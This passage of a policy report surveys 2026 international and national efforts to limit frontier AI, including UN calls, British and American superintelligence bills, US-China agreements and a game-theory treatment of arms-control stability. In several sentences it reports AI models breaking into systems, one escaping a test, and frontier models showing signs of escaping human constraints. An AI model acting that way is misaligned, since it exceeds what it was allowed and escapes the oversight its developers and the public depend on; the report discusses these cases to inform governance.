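On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council at a session France had organised on malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control of it. According to Aguirre, the speakers asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests were milder than Amodei's essay of eleven days earlier, and close to Altman's own in June. He had called for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards at a G7 summit in France, as Associated Press' *French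 President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports.

The Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, so in principle it could impose a limit on AI faster than any treaty conference could. But the United States and China are two of the five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution. Donald Trump had also told the General Assembly the day before that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme".

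Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted each country to act immediately on its own. In its response, the institute proposed that every country license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and bar companies from its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements.

### The Stubb-Støre call

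Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched a joint appeal in New York on 21 September. The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
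2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The leaders do not ask for a ban, a pause or even a slowdown. Roytburg describes them as urging binding safety measures, which is stronger than the text of their call. They ask companies for "mandatory" testing but do not ask governments to require it by law. They also leave the thresholds undefined. Governments would have to negotiate all such details, as the Hindustan Times (2026) points out.

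Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Future of Life Institute counted 22, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 and the European Commission. The list published by Stubb's office has 22 names, but these include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so it covers 20 countries. Among them are Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Turkey.

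France was not on that list, although President Emmanuel Macron also pressed for stronger controls at the UN that week. Britain, Japan, India, the United States and China were missing too. Other leaders can still add their names, so the list may have grown since September.

Macron produced a separate text, the Paris Call for AI safety, at an online meeting on 9 November. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the heads of eight other governments and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed. All except France had already joined the Stubb-Støre call, so the new text did little to widen the group of governments.

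Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Paris Call. Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and evaluators are to examine malicious use and loss of control. Macron's office specified no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

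The most useful part of the two texts for campaigners is the third request in the Stubb-Støre call, for an institution that could set thresholds and verify compliance. Such an institution would need many of the same inspectors and technical methods as a ban. If governments built one to enforce testing standards, they could later have it enforce stricter limits. But the signatories agreed only to explore the idea, and nearly all the companies with the most advanced models are in countries that did not sign.

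### The Red Lines deadline

Governments are not meeting the end-of-2026 deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They are not negotiating on frontier AI and have not taken the preliminary steps the organisers suggested.

The organisers can claim a little more progress on autonomous weapons, though October's vote for negotiations resulted more from the separate UN talks than from the red lines campaign.

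### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, did not sign the Stubb-Støre call, although he said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee what the agreement might contain. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under the first three, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check how well developers manage the risks. The fourth, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

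Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was "highly uncertain", but believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also warned that AI had come much closer in recent months to improving itself without human involvement. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

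The compact would not be a ban, but Burnham's core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI. A strict version of that principle would rule out AI that designs its successors without human direction, which campaigners want banned. Burnham has not said that the compact would be binding, or what would happen to a country that ignored it.

The G20 has a great advantage over the groups behind the Finnish and French texts because both the United States and China belong to it. But its members decide by consensus, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in the passages on governing AI. Turobov takes this as evidence that cooperation can survive when relations between states are bad. It may also show that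 governments readily agree on non-binding principles, like those the G20 adopted in 2019.

Time is another difficulty. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but the leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the British government was also having trouble agreeing on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

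### ControlAI and Alex Sobel's bill

ControlAI lobbies legislators and drafts laws for them to introduce. By autumn 2026, more than 125 British parliamentarians supported its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, according to the Labour MP Alex Sobel.

Months earlier, in January, a member of the House of Lords had asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records. Sobel and ControlAI also tried a narrower measure, an amendment that would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar "kill switch" in the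 Lords, but the government rejected it.

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, under a rule that gives an ordinary MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids comparing machines with people, but it is no easier to apply in advance than others, so most of the draft deals with steps that come before superintelligence.

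Suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and tell the government how much capacity the largest ones used. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule.

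The draft also makes it a crime to work towards automating AI research. The offence applies only when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and nobody has approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore stay within the law by having a researcher sign off on each stage, even if the researcher approved nearly everything.

The rules on dangerous skills would be harder to satisfy. A model that becomes better at programming generally becomes better at hacking too, and under the draft, courts must presume a substantial risk when someone's work has materially improved one of the listed skills. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might struggle to train a new general-purpose model under these rules. The draft would probably slow frontier AI, although ControlAI says it wants to ban superintelligence and leave other AI development alone.

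Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, published a letter asking Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

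The government said that Sobel's bill was not the right approach, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. On 19 November, the Welsh MP Ben Lake led what *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs did not debate Sobel's bill on 13 November.

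This bill is very unlikely to become law. Bills from individual MPs rarely do without the government's help, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would make little further progress. A broader AI law is more likely, since Parliament's human rights committee has also called for one, but it might not include a ban.

### The Canadian statement

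In Canada, ControlAI has gathered signatures for a statement but has not produced a bill. The signatories want the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. They include the Liberal MPs Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, four Conservative MPs and seven senators, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs.

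The statement is not legislation, so Parliament has nothing to vote on. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Stubb-Støre call and Canada joined the Paris Call, so the government accepts the need for international oversight, but it has not adopted the lawmakers' demand for a prohibition.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. MeriTalk dates its introduction to 3 September, which would make it older than Sobel's bill, but Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press both reported it as new on the 23rd. The act is much broader than the British bill because it would impose an open-ended pause on all advanced AI development.

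| | ControlAI's draft for Sobel's bill (UK) | Sanders-Casar bill (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the authorities | AI that exceeds human cognition across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Rules for other advanced AI | Precautions against four dangerous skills; a ban on automating AI research without human approval | A pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules, then federal approval before deployment |
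| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Heaviest penalty for companies | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | Forced dissolution |
| International policy | A duty to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings twice a year | Pursuit of international agreements, backed by export controls |

The table's American definition comes from the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. MeriTalk quotes a different definition from a summary of the bill. Under that definition, superintelligence includes AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet it. The bill's exact wording would therefore determine whether the permanent ban applied to existing products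 or only to a future technology.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. But it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules.

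Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won both houses in the November midterm elections. A Democratic majority would not be enough to enact it while Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when the current Congress ends. It has almost no chance of becoming law before the next presidential election, although it may influence what Democratic candidates promise.

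Narrower measures have more bipartisan support. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. ControlAI has also shown congressional offices in both parties its own draft bill, which would prohibit superintelligence without pausing other AI.

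### Whether to wait for a treaty

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticised the Stubb-Støre call for overlooking laws that already exist. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that society is losing control of the companies that make AI, rather than of the technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. According to cash.ch, Spielkamp said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and laws against hacking. He thinks that if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions, their irresponsible behaviour would soon end.

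Spielkamp is right that treaties take a long time. States have talked about autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty, and the Manchester Compact, which may not be binding, is at least a year away. Prosecutors also would not need a definition of superintelligence to investigate a company whose AI had broken into somebody's computers.

Existing law has gaps, however. Hacking offences usually require intent, which would be hard to prove if a test had gone wrong. These laws also apply only after a break-in, so a company that built a dangerous system in its own data centre without attacking anyone would not have broken them.

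Campaigners for a treaty make a different objection, that no country's laws can stop development elsewhere. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) argued that fragmented national efforts would not be enough to manage a technology that crosses borders. Sobel's bill has this weakness too. In ControlAI's draft, work done wholly outside the United Kingdom is not an offence, so a company could move its research to the United States and continue.

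ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, accepts that a national ban is not enough and wants governments to combine it with an international one. He proposes a coalition of strong countries rather than a global regulator. Its members would ban superintelligence at home, make agreements with other countries one by one, and use the West's control over advanced chips to check compliance and deter cheating. A British law might help start such a coalition, but it would restrain few of the leading developers unless the United States joined.

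Aguirre's proposal to exclude unsafe companies from national markets is a possible middle course, because it would put pressure on foreign developers without waiting for their governments to act. It would work best against companies that depend on selling their models abroad, but would do little to stop a military project or a company that kept its most capable system for its own research.

The two remedies are compatible, since governments could enforce existing laws while they negotiate new ones. The deeper disagreement is about the danger. Spielkamp attributes it to reckless companies, which penalties could make more careful. Miotti believes that nobody could control a superintelligence, however careful its developer, in which case prosecution afterward would be too late.

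## How the United States and China have responded

A ban on frontier AI most needs the United States and China, but neither has agreed to limit its own AI development. Still, both governments say people must stay in control of the technology, and their presidents discussed it at three summits in 2026. What the two countries signed, refused and kept building that year is a fair test of how far competition decides their policy.

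### Trump's reasons for not slowing down

The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). The armed forces have acted on this view. In May 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In September the department's head, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

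Donald Trump gave his fullest answer to campaigners at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* quotes him as saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to those who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, though the Justice Department would watch AI closely. He objected that the danger was exaggerated and that foreigners would be supervising an American industry.

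Four days later, after talks with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He also did not want to share the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

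American company heads usually give the opposite reason, the fear of being overtaken. Together, the two arguments give a country a reason not to slow down whether it is protecting a lead or trying to catch up.

On November 20, after returning from a third meeting with Xi, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details and called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Technology outages at home had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

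Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. That week he had also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. These remarks are consistent if he mainly opposes rules made by an international body and would accept a few agreed directly with Xi. A ban on superintelligence would probably still destroy more value than he would accept, since investors price the leading AI companies partly on what they expect them to build next.

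### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which in this case means frontier AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each promised four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
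2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports of everybody else.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. The accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). However, the signatories wrote that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports.

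The accord does not limit how capable a model may become, so a company could honour all four layers while building superintelligence as fast as it could. The external auditors could later be useful as treaty inspectors, but for now they will look for faulty controls, and nobody has asked them to check whether a company has stopped at an agreed point.

Trump made the purpose clear when he said at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

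### Export controls

The US government imposes binding limits on China's access to AI hardware. The best chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

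American officials disagree about how strictly to limit chip sales to China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips there, while the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, takes a harder line. According to KJZZ, Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would not mind selling none. But he also said that China makes chips too, and that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

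Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply of chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to push their companies towards self-sufficiency.

Some campaigners' plans for a ban rely on the West's control of advanced chips to check compliance and punish cheating. Current export controls preserve that power for the United States for now, but it shrinks as China learns to make more of its own chips. The controls also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that any American proposal to limit AI is another attempt to hold China back.

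### China's support for control without a slowdown

Chinese leaders have talked about losing control of AI more readily than Trump has. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That year, China's foreign ministry also supported UN talks on an institution to govern AI.

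MIRI wants a ban, and the quotations it chose for its memo suggest China might accept one. Some of the starkest come from scientists, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has signed both 2023 statements on general-purpose AI. Zeng and Andrew Yao help lead CnAISDA, which MIRI describes as China's AI safety institute, so they have some standing with the government. However, the memo does not show any official asking for development to stop.

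In September 2026, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development, or "pacing", the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo was milder the next day, saying that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and pointing to the newly released version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. He also repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

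NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's idea a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls on China. His programme would have slowed American companies a little and Chinese ones perhaps a great deal. Beijing's reaction shows that it rejects a slowdown on those terms, but not how it would respond to an offer of equal limits.

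The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, takes a very similar position. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Zhong Yan wrote on Qiushi's website that the answer was to govern AI faster while developing it, and certainly not to refuse to develop it. Zhong blamed the incident on the American preference for leaving AI to the market, but also described European regulation as too strict for innovation.

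In November Qiushi printed a long essay by Qing Yuan with a much more alarming passage. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, in a shorter article on the obstacles to global governance, so its inclusion is unlikely to have been a mistake.

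But the warning takes up one sentence, and the remedies Qing proposes are much milder and don't include a pause. Qing says each country should choose its own way of regulating AI and leave industry room to experiment. Qing also wants governments to draw safety red lines, but names none. Because rival blocs are unlikely to agree on everything soon, Qing says they should begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing also attacks "individual countries" for export controls and for forming small clubs outside the UN.

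China did not join the Stubb-Støre call of September either, although it was the most prominent proposal made at the UN that week. China's own doctrine does not easily explain this, because China generally supports the UN, and the call asked UN members, among other things, to explore an international institution, which China had supported in 2023. It may have disliked a text that others had written, or the demand for independent evaluators inside its companies.

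### Four agreements between the presidents

The two governments have made more progress with each other than either has in larger groups.

| Meeting | What the presidents agreed on AI | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Biden and Xi | AI should not control nuclear weapons | Public agreement by both leaders |
| May 2026, Beijing, Trump and Xi | The governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI | Confirmation by China's foreign ministry |
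| September 2026, Washington, Trump and Xi | A channel for AI incidents; the next session of the dialogue by November | A White House fact sheet and a Chinese statement |
| November 2026, Shenzhen, Trump and Xi | Humans should be involved in military decisions; unspecified "joint guardrails" | Remarks by Bessent and Trump |

The May agreement was only to hold talks. A foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

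The September summit added a dialogue and an incident channel. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The incident channel is more practical, and some people have likened it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if another American model escaped from a test and broke into a company's servers, the White House could decide that the incident did not concern China.

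The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that such working-level arrangements might make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy alone could.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese experts compared their tests, they might agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. A treaty would need that agreement, but comparing tests would not commit either country to act on the results.

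The Shenzhen understanding is the closest the two countries have come to a rule since 2024, but its content is unclear. Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and said in the same interview that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The first wording could require human involvement when a drone picks a target, while the second would let the drone pick its own target if a person had ordered the operation. VOA reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi spoke only of working together to keep AI under human control and did not mention the military.

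Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He expects fatal mistakes to recur until one is catastrophic.

None of these agreements limits the development of AI or requires either country to stop work on any model, chip or research project. When CNBC asked Bessent how the military understanding fitted with winning the AI race, he replied that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead". The Chinese preference for starting with less sensitive subjects also leads to agreements that leave development unrestricted. So far, competition has confined cooperation to subjects where neither side gives up much.

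### Whether a ban would hand China the lead

The main American argument against limits is that China would continue development and win. This argument depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

The case for racing ahead in AI rests on the assumption that the leader will have a large and lasting advantage. Trump states this as a fact, and both countries' armed forces act as if it might be true. China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, according to Liao. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage would last, and a rival a year behind could catch up if the leader's progress slowed.

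The claim that China would not stop has better support. Chinese officials dismissed the September proposal within days, and Chinese writers reject the idea of refusing to develop AI. China also used the Shanghai conference in July to form AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, which suggests it is competing for customers as well as capability.

It also matters how far China is behind the United States. Trump's estimates ranged from one year to two in a single answer, and Bessent thinks China's chip industry is many years behind. If they are right, American companies could slow down for some months and still lead. Amodei, who announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, nevertheless warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi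 summit?* (2026).

Bessent also argues that an American lead protects other countries, because AI-based attacks come from "dangerous" Chinese models and the best defence is a stronger American model. He exaggerates, because American models also carried out break-ins during the year. But defenders need models at least as good as the attackers', and a country that stopped development while others continued would eventually lack them.

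These points make a strong case against an American pause that China does not join, but a much weaker one against a limit on both countries, which is what most campaigners now ask for. A treaty that froze frontier AI at its present level would preserve the American lead, so China would have more reason than the United States to object. Trump's position makes sense only if he expects the lead to grow or China to cheat. His statements do not address the technical question of whether inspectors could catch cheating.

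Those who favour limits reply that neither country gains from a system it cannot control, because if the system killed people or took power from governments, it would not matter which country had built it. Analysts who spoke to ABC News accepted that an extinction event would devastate both countries, though they disagreed about how likely it was. An expert quoted in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, says both sides increasingly recognise that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

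This reply is sound, but it persuades only people who think loss of control is a real possibility. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good". A government that expects to control its own superintelligence, and fears its rival's, will keep racing even if it accepts that an uncontrolled one would be a disaster. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

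### What would show willingness to accept limits

Trump and Xi give up almost nothing by saying that humans should stay in control, since nearly everyone agrees and each can decide for himself what control means. Such a statement may also do little to bind a country. A year after Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear command, the US voted against it at the UN.

Better evidence would be a step that required a government to give up money, secrecy or freedom of action. The easiest such step would be to publish the Shenzhen understanding with a definition of a major military operation. Congress could pass the two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement in the US armed forces. The two governments could list the incidents that each must report through the new channel, including embarrassing ones. Trump could ask Congress to turn the accord into law,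 with auditors whom the companies do not choose.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly named a capability that its own developers must not build, or let the other country check for compliance. A government ready for a real limit would do both. China could do this at home without waiting for the United States, and it would be far more convincing than another reference to red lines. The United States could offer to relax some chip controls in return for inspections, but it has not publicly done so.

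The next opportunity is the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says that Xi will attend (АиФ, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), and it would be their fourth meeting of the year. The summit is unlikely to produce much on AI. By July the United States had cut back the agenda and was treating the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents, according to diplomatic sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). The two presidents still have to work out the details of the promised joint guardrails, and as of early December neither government had published a draft.

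## Theory of when rival states accept limits

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why two governments that both prefer a limit can still fail to adopt one.

### Two versions of the same choice

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race to build a dangerous AI system or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff R. If both race, each gets P, which is lower. A state that races alone gets T, and the state it leaves behind gets S, which is lower still.

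Whether rival states accept limits depends mainly on whether a state gains more by building a dangerous AI system while the other holds back than it does when both hold back. If it does, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. If building the system alone is worse than mutual restraint, because the state that builds it also endangers itself, they are in an assurance game. Each then wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

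| Outcome for a state | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | R | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | T | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | P | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | S | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the last column come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. It assumes, as the case for racing does, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this advantage coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the system escaped control, it could overpower its builder's army as easily as any other. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government.

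An assurance game can still end in a race if the two sides don't trust each other. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be at least even. A mild preference for mutual restraint is enough to make the race an assurance game, as Katzke and Futerman say, but the milder the preference, the more trust the two sides need.

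In another hypothetical case, a government builds superintelligence despite the danger. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Verification could change its decision by lowering the 20% estimate, and new evidence of danger could change it by raising the 10% estimate.

Whether governments see an assurance game therefore depends on their beliefs. Trump's remark that there will probably be no second place suggests he sees a prisoner's dilemma.

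### How quickly cheating must come to light

In a prisoner's dilemma that the states play only once, neither can trust the other's promise to hold back. If they play it repeatedly, each can threaten to resume racing when the other cheats. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one, so that a patient government has a d close to 1. Suppose that cheating goes undetected for k periods, and that both states then race forever.

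A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T for k periods and P afterwards, for a total of [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k,

which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the table's figures for a prisoner's dilemma, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating is detected after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, d must be at least about 0.84, so only a fairly patient government would keep its word.

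The threshold also depends on how dangerous a government believes racing alone to be. If a government decides that it is riskier than it thought and lowers T from 5 to 4, the four-period threshold falls from 0.84 to 0.76. Once T is no higher than R, the agreement holds however impatient the government is. Campaigners can therefore make a limit more stable by convincing governments of the danger, and engineers can do so by finding ways to detect cheating sooner.

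The derivation assumes the other state responds as soon as it discovers the cheating. NIPP (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, k should include the months or years politicians spend deciding how to respond, and faster inspections alone would not make it small.

The repeated-game argument also assumes that rivals will have a later chance to punish a cheat. If a state could win the race permanently before anyone noticed the cheating, the threat to resume racing would not deter it. This is the main reason repeated games fit trade disputes better than superintelligence.

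Finally, a single value of R leaves out the bargaining over terms. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the economist Thomas Schelling identified a tension between the benefits rivals share by cooperating and each one's wish for the best possible deal. The United States and China could both prefer some limit over a race but never agree on which limit.

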